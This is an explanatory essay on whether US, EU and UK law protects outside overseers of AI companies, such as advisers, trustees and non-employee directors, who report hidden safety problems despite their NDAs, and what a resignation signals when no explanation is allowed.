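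The auditors would give their full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. How much the public learns depends on who does the redacting, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies currently have considerable control. Developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have to negotiate these terms. The proposal calls for standard terms, under which a company could correct factual errors but not put undue pressure on the conclusions.

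It also grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the lowest level. At the highest level, which was not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. So even an auditor who is free to publish may have to rely on much of what the company tells her.

Many of the precautions that Homewood and colleagues recommended limit what reviewers can take away but leave them free to reach their own conclusions. For example, a company can log every file a reviewer opens or make her read documents in a supervised room. An overseer who read the pathogen test this way would have no copy to lose, so the company would have less reason to forbid her from saying that the model had failed.

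The same researchers set out several options for what a company could publish. The most modest is to announce only that a review took place, which might reassure readers even if the company had done badly. A more ambitious option is to publish the overall result and give key stakeholders a summary privately. The most open is to publish the summary and share the detailed results privately. The researchers also suggested that the LTBT could receive a detailed report like the one that goes to the board. This would help a trustee who doesn't know which tests to ask about, but she would still need permission to share its contents with anyone else.

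## When US law lets an overseer report to the authorities

US law sometimes lets an overseer take confidential information to an authority without the company's permission, whatever her contract says. This permission comes from various federal and state laws, written mostly with employees in mind, rather than from one general statute. For each law, an overseer has to check whether it covers her post, which authority she may tell, and what kind of problem she may report. The laws also differ in whether they protect her from a lawsuit over her NDA, from retaliation, or from both.

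An unpaid adviser is in the weakest legal position. Such an adviser might sit on an AI company's safety council and learn that the company left the pathogen test out of its safety report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the missing carve-out

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned that February and later testified to a US Senate committee about the terms. He said that employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anybody they had, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

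The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement clauses and promised not to take back vested equity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

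In July, *The Washington Post* published a complaint that anonymous whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive any reward for reporting. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not normally confirm its investigations, so outsiders can't tell what it did with a complaint unless it brings a case.

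An agreement like this can silence people even if no court would enforce it and the company never sues. An employee who reads a blanket ban on disclosure will probably assume that it covers regulators too. She needs a lawyer to find out otherwise, and if the agreement is itself secret, she may hesitate to show it to one. One sentence saying that nothing in the agreement prevents reports to government agencies would remove most of the problem, as it would in an adviser's NDA. A trustee of the LTBT has no equity to lose, but can misread an unqualified NDA as easily as an employee can.

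### Reports to the SEC

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which helps outside overseers more than any other US rule. Its text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from impeding an "individual" who wants to contact the SEC's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The word "individual" is broad enough to cover a trustee, a director or an unpaid adviser. If a director, member or agent of an organisation contacts the SEC about it, the rule also expressly allows the SEC's staff to talk to her without asking the organisation's lawyers.

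The SEC has enforced Rule 21F-17 mostly against employers. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* examined settled cases since 2015, in which the SEC objected to terms in separation agreements and other employee documents. The rule also applies to privately held companies, such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC penalised in 2023.

The SEC has also used the rule to protect people who never worked for the company. The law firm Paul Hastings advised investment firms to check that their agreements with investors comply too. *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* discusses a settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their own clients. Bishop observed in it that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone, and used his title to question whether the SEC's authority reaches that far. A company seeking to enforce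 an adviser's NDA could raise the same question in court.

The adviser can use the rule only if she suspects a securities violation, and a company's silence about a test may not be one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. The adviser therefore has something to report if the company told investors that its models had passed every safety test, but she may have nothing if it never mentioned biological risks. The rule she would use also has an exception for agreements that protect lawyers' confidential work for a client. This exception matters most to directors, because they often hear about problems from the company's lawyers.

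Rule 21F-17 protects the overseer's communication with the SEC, while protection from retaliation comes from a different part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. When it adopted its whistleblower rules, the SEC (2011) summarised the act as prohibiting retaliation "by employers". An adviser with no employer, a trustee or a non-employee director would therefore struggle to use this protection.

The Supreme Court narrowed this protection further in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. He did not tell the SEC, and the company fired him. All nine justices agreed that he had no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

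An overseer is likely to report problems internally, as Somers did, because her job is to raise them with the board or the managers. Even if a court treated a director as an employee, she would have no Dodd-Frank protection until she also reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal reports, but only those made by employees of listed companies or of their contractors.

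### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals who report wrongdoing limited immunity. They are not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)).

Anyone can use this immunity, including an unpaid adviser, and the official may work for the federal government, a state or a city. Because the immunity also covers disclosures to a lawyer, an adviser who suspects a violation can show a lawyer the test results and get legal advice without exposing herself to a trade secret claim.

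But the immunity applies only to trade secret law. Its wording does not cover claims that she broke her NDA or a fiduciary duty, and it does not stop the company from removing her. She may also have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurance company's claim against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish his immunity.

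The act also encourages companies to mention the immunity in NDAs with employees, contractors and consultants. A company that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed in a trade secret case. Many NDAs therefore contain a paragraph on section 1833(b), which an overseer could easily mistake for general permission to report.

### California's SB 53

California has gone further than the federal government to protect employees of AI companies who make reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from making certain reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and they may not retaliate against her for making them.

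Unusually, she may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk even if she does not suspect that the company has broken the law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is expert-level help with making a biological weapon, so the pathogen test could well qualify. But the act excludes risks from information that people can find in a substantially similar form without the model, so the company might answer that the same steps were already available elsewhere.

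None of this protects an outside overseer. SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that other whistleblower regimes cover volunteers and board members, but SB 53 and California's Labor Code do not. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A non-employee director therefore receives employees' warnings, but the act does not protect her if she passes one on to the attorney general.

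The California Legislature's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, would have covered the adviser, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It defined "employee" to include contractors and "unpaid advisors" involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm from the most powerful models. These people could have reported an unreasonable risk of such harm to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The bill would have barred developers from using terms of employment to prevent a report or retaliating against the person who made it.

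Even SB 1047 would have left gaps in its protection of overseers. The San Francisco Public Press listed board members among the people the bill protected, but the bill named corporate officers, and a non-employee director usually isn't one. Anthropic pays LTBT trustees for their time, so a trustee would not have counted as an unpaid adviser and would have had to argue that she was a contractor.

The two bills also differ in what the public might learn. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have published a complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed, if this served the public interest. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general may share these reports with other parts of government and, from January 2027, must produce an annual report that contains only anonymised and aggregated information about them.

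The July 2025 draft of SB 53, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), also protected outside organisations that assess catastrophic risks for a developer, along with their staff. These protections had gone by September, when the committee's analysis of *SB 53* (2025) listed the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. He also thought that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the protection unfairly.

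That concern is reasonable for reports to the press but weaker here, because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and within the company, and officials can keep trade secrets confidential. Outside overseers are also few compared with a developer's contractors, so legislators could have included them without extending protection to thousands of people.

The governor had asked a group of experts for advice after his veto. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), treated coverage of contractors and other third parties as a trade-off between stronger accountability and higher costs. It set aside the question an outside overseer most needs answered, which is how whistleblower protections should interact with NDAs. Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, later served as a trustee of the LTBT.

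### How SB 53 still helps an overseer

SB 53 indirectly helps outside overseers by making more kinds of secrecy illegal. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow their published safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments made under those frameworks and the results. The law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

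If a large developer ran the pathogen test under its framework and left it out of the required summary, it may well have broken the law. The adviser would then have a suspected violation to report, which the trade secret immunity requires, even though SB 53 itself does not protect her. The company could still defend some omissions, because the act permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

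She can also call the attorney general's hotline for people with information about violations of the law. The attorney general must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but this would rarely suit the adviser, because most such incidents involve actual harm and a dangerous test result is not enough. Neither channel gives a non-employee a defence if the company finds out and sues.

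### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. As introduced, the New York Legislature's *A. 6453* would have protected "unpaid advisors" who worked on the risk of critical harm from frontier models. They could have reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of such harm to the attorney general even if the developer had broken no law, and the developer could not have prevented or punished the report.

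Lawmakers later dropped the whole section, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirmed that the final act contains no whistleblower protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York Legislature's *S. 8828*, does include a ban on misleading statements and a channel for public incident reports, both much like California's. It also preserves people's rights under other laws.

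The most important of those is section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which prohibits retaliation for reporting a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers independent contractors as well as employees. LawAI noted that it applies even when the danger threatens a single person, whereas SB 53 requires a threat to more than 50 people or enormous damage to property. A paid consultant in New York might therefore have better protection than one in California. An unpaid adviser would have to persuade a court that she was a contractor. The section is also aimed at retaliation rather than lawsuits over an NDA.

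### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would do something similar nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but does not name trustees, directors or unpaid advisers.

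People it covers could go to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior at the company. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The company could not retaliate, and no contract could waive these rights.

The bill made little headway in its first months. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from the California legal publisher CEB, described federal proposals as "stalled" in January 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. According to the San Francisco Public Press, President Trump ordered the US attorney general in December 2025 to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a new federal statute could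 remove California's protections as well as add to them.

### When a court may refuse to enforce an NDA

An overseer whom no statute protects can still argue that enforcing her NDA would violate public policy. This defense was created by judges and applies to contracts of every kind. Under the usual test, a court refuses to enforce a promise only if the public interest that enforcement would damage clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Courts look for that public interest mainly in legislation and earlier judgments.

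The defence is strongest when someone reports a suspected violation to the agency that enforces the law in question. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a drug company from using settlement agreements to keep employees from talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The court reasoned that the agency could not do its job if companies could buy witnesses' silence.

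The defence weakens as the overseer discloses more than she needs to. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied nearly 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. The appeals court was willing to consider a public-policy exception to her confidentiality agreement, but held that it would not excuse indiscriminate copying on that scale. An adviser who reports the test in a two-page letter has a much better argument than one who downloads the whole folder.

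The adviser's case is weaker still when nobody has broken a law. She could argue that the public has an obvious interest in knowing about a model that helps people make pathogens. The company would answer that legislators have considered which AI dangers people may report and who may report them, and left her out. California's rejection of SB 1047 would support that argument.

An adviser can't know in advance how a judge will weigh these interests, and may have to pay a lawyer through much of a lawsuit before finding out. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, described Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to take this kind of risk. Wylie risked liability under his NDAs by revealing how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. His disclosures led to several federal inquiries, but a public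 benefit of that size is harder to see beforehand, when someone is deciding whether to speak.

### The adviser's two cases

In the first version of the adviser's case, the company is a large developer with outside investors. The company tells investors and the public that its tests found no serious biological risk, although its managers have read the result of the pathogen test. The adviser reasonably suspects that the company has misled investors and broken SB 53.

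In the second version, the company trains frontier models but earns only $300 million a year, so SB 53 does not require it to publish its risk assessments. It releases the model with the weak filter and makes no claims about biological risks to anyone. The danger to the public is the same, but the company has broken no law by keeping quiet. (A large developer might reach the same position if the test was an informal experiment outside its safety framework.)

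| Law or bill | The company misled investors and broke SB 53 | The company kept quiet lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | The company may not use the NDA to stop her from telling the SEC | She has no securities violation to report |
| Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation | Probably no protection, because she has no employer | No protection |
| Trade secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Protects a confidential report to an official or lawyer from trade secret claims | No protection, because she suspects no violation |
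| California's SB 53 | No protection, because she is not an employee | No protection |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have protected her from contract claims and retaliation | Would have given the same protection |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | No whistleblower protection | No whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act as introduced | Would have protected her from contract claims and retaliation | Would have given the same protection |
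| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Would protect her only if she counted as a contractor and suspected a federal violation or an unaddressed danger | Would protect her only if she counted as a contractor and the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger |
| Public-policy defence | Fairly strong for a limited report to the right agency | Weak and unpredictable |

In the first version, her safest course is to see a lawyer and then write to the SEC about the misleading statement, enclosing only what she needs to support her report. Reporting the breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general would be riskier because, although the trade secret immunity would cover the report, she would need the public-policy defence if the company sued her under the NDA. Whichever authority she chose, the company could probably drop her from the council.

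The adviser may not know which version of the case she is in. If she sees the test at a council meeting, she won't necessarily have read what the company told its investors, or know whether the test was part of its safety framework. The SEC's rule applies to "possible" violations and the trade secret immunity to "suspected" ones, so she does not have to be right. But she needs some reason to suspect a violation beyond the fact that a model is dangerous.

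If the company's silence is lawful, nothing stops the adviser from calling an official, but no statute clearly protects her if she does. An employee at the same meeting who assesses the model's biological risks would have much stronger protection. If he reasonably believed that the release posed a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 would let him report the same test to the attorney general, and the company could neither enforce his NDA to stop him nor lawfully fire him for it. The adviser can share her worries with him, since he already knows about the test, but she would then be relying on him to report it.

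## When EU and UK law protects an overseer who speaks

The adviser might not need to rely on an employee if she worked in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects volunteers and non-executive directors as well as employees. The United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to apply the Directive, and its own law protects only "workers", which excludes many overseers.

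### Who the Whistleblower Directive covers

A directive tells EU member states what their own laws must achieve, so an overseer would rely on a national law, such as France's or Ireland's. Member states had to pass these laws by December 2021. Those laws may give people more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

Article 4 covers people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context". It lists employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members". A non-employee director clearly qualifies. A paid adviser would usually count as self-employed and an unpaid one as a volunteer. The protection continues after the work ends, so an overseer can report after resigning.

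It is less clear that the Directive covers a trustee, because she sits on a separate trust and not on a body of the company. She has some good arguments that it does. Article 4's list of protected people is only a minimum, and the Directive also covers information about another organisation that someone deals with through her work. A trustee of the LTBT could even argue that she is a shareholder, since the trustees hold Anthropic's Class T shares. But a court would have to accept one of these arguments, whereas the text expressly covers directors.

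The Directive also prohibits retaliation against "facilitators", who help someone make a report. If an employee explained the pathogen test to the adviser so that she could report it accurately, the company could not lawfully punish him for that.

### Reporting to an authority or the public

The overseer needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in an area the Directive covers, such as product safety, public health or privacy. Article 5 also covers lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will.

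Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but Article 10 lets them go straight to an authority. This matters for overseers because a company doesn't have to open its internal reporting channel to anyone except its workers. The authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what it is doing about it within three months, or six in justified cases. It may use trade secrets in the report only as far as its follow-up requires.

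Article 15 protects people who go public in two main situations. In the first, the overseer has already reported to an authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed. In the second, she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it could cause irreversible damage. She can also go public without first reporting to the authority if she reasonably expects it to retaliate or to be ineffective, perhaps because it is colluding with the company.

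The overseer who read the pathogen test would have a good case for going public at once if the company had released the model's weights, because nobody could recall the copies that thousands of people had downloaded. Her case would be weaker if the model ran only on the company's servers, because the company could then fix the filter within days of a call from a regulator.

If she follows these rules, Article 21 frees her from liability for breaking a confidentiality duty, and it expressly covers lawsuits over trade secrets and defamation. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, so she could publish the test result but probably not the prompts that defeat the filter. If the company drops her from its council afterwards, a court must presume retaliation unless the company proves it had a good reason. Article 24 prevents any agreement from waiving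 these rights, so an NDA would not block her defence in court even if it had no exception for such disclosures.

The Directive does not change the rules on classified information or legal professional privilege. A director who learned of the problem from the company's lawyers would need advice before passing on what they told her.

### Breaches of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, an overseer could rely on the Directive only if the problem also broke a law the Directive already covered, such as a rule on product safety.

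The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. The amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until those rules apply, overseers have no breach of them to report. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Article 55 is the most useful of these rules for the adviser. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever their revenue. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Even if the company could lawfully keep quiet about the test in the United States, releasing the model in the EU with the weak filter could breach Article 55.

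The company would answer that it had assessed the risk and added a filter, as the Act requires. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the filter was good enough. The adviser would keep her protection even if regulators sided with the company, provided her view was reasonable when she reported it.

She would have less to report before the release. Article 2(8) of the Act (reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A dangerous result from a model that the company never releases is therefore unlikely to be a breach. But if the company plans to launch the model next week with the weak filter, she could argue that a breach is very likely.

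### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own channel for such reports in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone "professionally connected" to a developer can use it, which should include trustees and advisers. They can send documents anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

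eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists the deadlines. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. It then gives feedback within the same time limits as a national authority.

The Commission's page on the tool has no usage figures, so it doesn't show whether overseers or anyone else have reported much through it. The July amendment may bring in more reports, because it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, a psychologist on OpenAI's Expert Council could now report most suspected breaches of the AI Act by ChatGPT to the AI Office.

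Anonymity may not protect an outside overseer much. If OpenAI had shown a document only to its small council and a few employees, it could quickly work out who might have sent it.

### Overseers of American companies

The AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore commit breaches of the kind that people may report under the Directive.

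It is less clear whether the Directive protects an overseer in the United States who reports a breach. Article 4 does not require people to live in the EU or to have a contract under EU law. But the Directive takes effect through the laws of member states, and published guidance for whistleblowers describes narrower protection than the Directive's text does. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu says people are protected if EU law governs their relationship with the company. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, also ties protection from retaliation to contracts under EU law.

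An adviser who lives in Dublin and signed her agreement with the company's Irish subsidiary has a strong claim to protection. One who lives in San Francisco and signed an NDA under California law can still send a report to EU authorities in Brussels, but the company could sue her in a California court, which has no duty to apply the Directive.

The hardest case is someone in between, such as a psychologist in Paris who advises the company by video call and has agreed that California law governs her NDA. She could argue that this choice of law is an attempt to waive her rights, which Article 24 forbids. A French court might well agree with her, but an American court might not, and the company would prefer to sue in the US. The company could remove this doubt by adding an exception to its NDAs for reports to the AI Office.

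### "Workers" in British law

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added protection for whistleblowers to the Employment Rights Act 1996. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and concerns a type of wrongdoing listed in the law. She must also use a proper channel, such as a regulator on an official list. The listed types of wrongdoing include danger to anyone's health or safety, so a worker could report the pathogen test even if the company had broken no law. Any term in her contract that barred her from doing so would be void.

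An overseer's main difficulty is showing that she is a worker. BCLP's *Can only workers be whistleblowers?* (2026) explains that the term covers employees and most people with a contract to do work personally. A paid adviser might qualify, unless she runs a business and the company is her client. An unpaid adviser may have no contract to work, even if she has signed an NDA.

### MacLennan v British Psychological Society

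Nigel MacLennan was an unpaid trustee and the president-elect of the British Psychological Society, a charity. He raised concerns about its finances and governance with the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The society expelled him in May 2021 after investigations that, it says, upheld bullying allegations against him. MacLennan denies the allegations and argued that the society had punished him for whistleblowing.

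An employment tribunal dismissed MacLennan's claim in 2023. It found no contract between him and the society, partly because members had elected him and the society did not dictate his duties. He also relied on *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), in which the Supreme Court used the European Convention on Human Rights to extend whistleblower protection to a judge who had no contract. The Convention protects freedom of expression and forbids unjustified discrimination in how people enjoy it. The tribunal held that his case was different, mainly because, unlike the judge, he received no salary.

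In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Nigel MacLennan v The British Psychological Society* (2024), Judge Tayler agreed with the lower tribunal that there was no contract but decided that it had focused too much on pay. According to BCLP, the lower tribunal should also have considered MacLennan's responsibilities, his duties and how likely he was to learn of wrongdoing. That last factor would help almost any outside overseer of an AI company, since companies appoint overseers partly to find problems. Judge Tayler did not decide whether trustees are protected and sent that question back to the lower tribunal.

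MacLennan lost again at the Employment Tribunal in *Dr N MacLennan v The British Psychological Society*, published in February 2026. Bates Wells' *Charity trustees as whistleblowers* quotes Judge Butler's reasons, which were that a trustee governs a charity and is not subordinate to it, can go directly to the Charity Commission, and has no job to lose. The judge accepted that the law treated MacLennan less favourably than a worker, but considered this justified because a trustee's claim could conflict with the duties of the post and cost the charity a great deal of money.

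Some of this reasoning would also count against a trustee or adviser of an AI company, who is not subordinate to its managers either. Other parts fit less well, because a large AI company can afford to defend a claim and has no regulator that, like the Charity Commission, must consider an overseer's concerns about every kind of misconduct. Unlike MacLennan, the LTBT's trustees are also paid.

The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and MacLennan's lawyers announced an appeal. They argued in Charity Times' *Trustee who lost landmark whistleblowing tribunal ruling to appeal* that trustees are legally obliged to disclose wrongdoing and should be protected when they do. Some people already report without that protection. The Charity Commission received 594 whistleblowing disclosures in the year to March 2026, 39% of them from volunteers and other non-employees, according to Civil Society's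 *Charity whistleblowing disclosures rise to record levels* (2026). These figures do not measure how many others stayed silent.

### Proposals for reform in Britain

In May, the business minister confirmed that the protections do not apply to charity trustees and invited responses on the issue to a coming consultation (Dearden, *Charities*, 2026). The government opened the consultation in October (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Resolving disputes enforcement* reports that the government is considering protecting more groups and asking whether the listed types of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the government has set no date for any change.

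Earlier government-backed research recommended extending the definition of "worker" to volunteers, contractors and non-executive directors, according to Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework*. This change would protect most outside overseers in Britain. The whistleblowing charity Protect pointed out that ministers could add trustees through secondary legislation, without a new act of Parliament.

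### How each type of overseer fares

The table applies to an overseer who reports a suspected breach to the right authority and who lives and works under the law in question.

| Overseer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid adviser | Can tell the SEC about a securities violation despite her NDA, but probably has no protection from removal | Has protection from lawsuits and retaliation as a volunteer | Probably has no protection, because she is not a worker |
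| Trustee | Can tell the SEC about a securities violation despite her NDA, but would struggle to claim protection from removal | Probably has protection, though Article 4 does not name trustees | Has no protection if she is an unpaid charity trustee, unless MacLennan's appeal or new legislation changes this; a paid trustee has a better argument |
| Non-employee director | Can tell the SEC about a securities violation, with limits on what she learned from the company's lawyers, but would struggle to claim protection from removal | Has protection under the express words of Article 4, except for legally privileged material | May have protection if her contract makes her a worker |

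An overseer with ties to more than one place can use more than one reporting system. If the adviser lives in Dublin and the company has misled American investors, she can report the weak filter to the AI Office and the misleading statement to the SEC. Irish law may not protect her for the SEC report, because the Directive covers breaches of EU law and the SEC is not an EU authority.

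## Resignation as a signal to the public

An overseer without legal protection can still resign. A Delaware director may resign at any time by giving the company notice, as Eckstein and Granov explain in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, and trustees and advisers can usually resign in much the same way. If the overseer in the pathogen example resigns after losing the argument over the filter, people will probably notice eventually that she has left. They may guess that something is wrong, but if her confidentiality duty outlasts her post, she can't tell them whether they are right.

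### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of a change, which he called voice. Someone who is loyal to an organisation will usually argue for longer before giving up on it. A shopkeeper who loses customers can see that something is wrong even if none of them complains. Voice takes more effort, but the people in charge learn from it what the problem is.

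An overseer's resignation doesn't reduce the company's sales, so it puts pressure on managers only if investors, employees, customers or officials hear about it and draw a conclusion. She also remains affected by what the company does. Hirschman gave the example of parents who move their child out of a failing public school but still live in a community that the school helps to shape. Similarly, an overseer who quits over the pathogen test could still catch the disease. Hirschman thought that for people in this position, leaving meant resigning in protest and continuing the fight from outside. Several employees of Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026.

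An NDA can prevent an overseer from pressing her objections in public, but she can still signal them in some ways without resigning. The LTBT's trustees can write something pointed in their commentary in Anthropic's annual report, or replace a director, which outsiders would notice. A director can vote against a release, although the public may never hear about the vote. Any overseer can refuse to let the company quote her in an announcement, and can talk about the dangers of AI in general without mentioning what she saw. For an adviser, though, resignation may be the only signal that is both visible and entirely within her control.

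An overseer could also take a middle course between silence and a full explanation by announcing that she is leaving over a disagreement she can't describe. American lawyers have a similar practice called noisy withdrawal, in which a lawyer stops acting for a client and disowns a document she prepared, but doesn't reveal what the client told her. A narrow NDA would probably allow such an announcement. If the NDA covers the company's internal discussions, even saying that there was a disagreement might breach it, and a non-disparagement clause would give the company another ground for complaint.

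### What an outsider can infer from a departure

How much people should infer from an unexplained resignation depends on how often overseers leave for ordinary reasons. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose 10,000 AI companies each have one outside overseer, and 5% of the companies, or 500, are hiding a serious safety problem. Over a year, an overseer has a 30% chance of leaving if her company is hiding such a problem and a 5% chance if it isn't. No overseer who leaves may explain why.

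Of the 500 overseers at companies with a hidden problem, 150 leave. So do 475 of the other 9,500, perhaps because they have found new jobs or fallen ill. An outsider who sees one of these 625 departures should put the chance of a serious problem at 150 in 625, or 24%. This is almost five times the initial 5%, and might justify a journalist's phone call or a regulator's letter. But in about three in four cases, the overseer left for an ordinary reason.

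Now suppose overseers may explain why they resign. If there is a serious problem, an overseer has a 25% chance of resigning and saying so. If there isn't, she has a 0.2% chance of resigning and wrongly claiming that there is. The total number of departures stays the same. Of the explanations given, 125 are justified and 19 are mistaken or malicious, so an explained resignation raises the estimated probability of a serious problem to 125 in 144, or about 87%.

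| What the outsider sees | Chance if there is a serious problem | Chance if there is not | Resulting estimate of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseers may not explain** | | | |
| She leaves | 30% | 5% | 24% |
| She stays | 70% | 95% | 3.7% |
| **Overseers may explain** | | | |
| She leaves and reports a serious problem | 25% | 0.2% | 87% |
| She leaves without reporting one | 5% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
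| She stays | 70% | 95% | 3.7% |

As the fourth row shows, when overseers are free to explain why they left, a departure without a complaint barely changes the estimate. A company that forbids explanations therefore casts some suspicion on every overseer who leaves for personal reasons.

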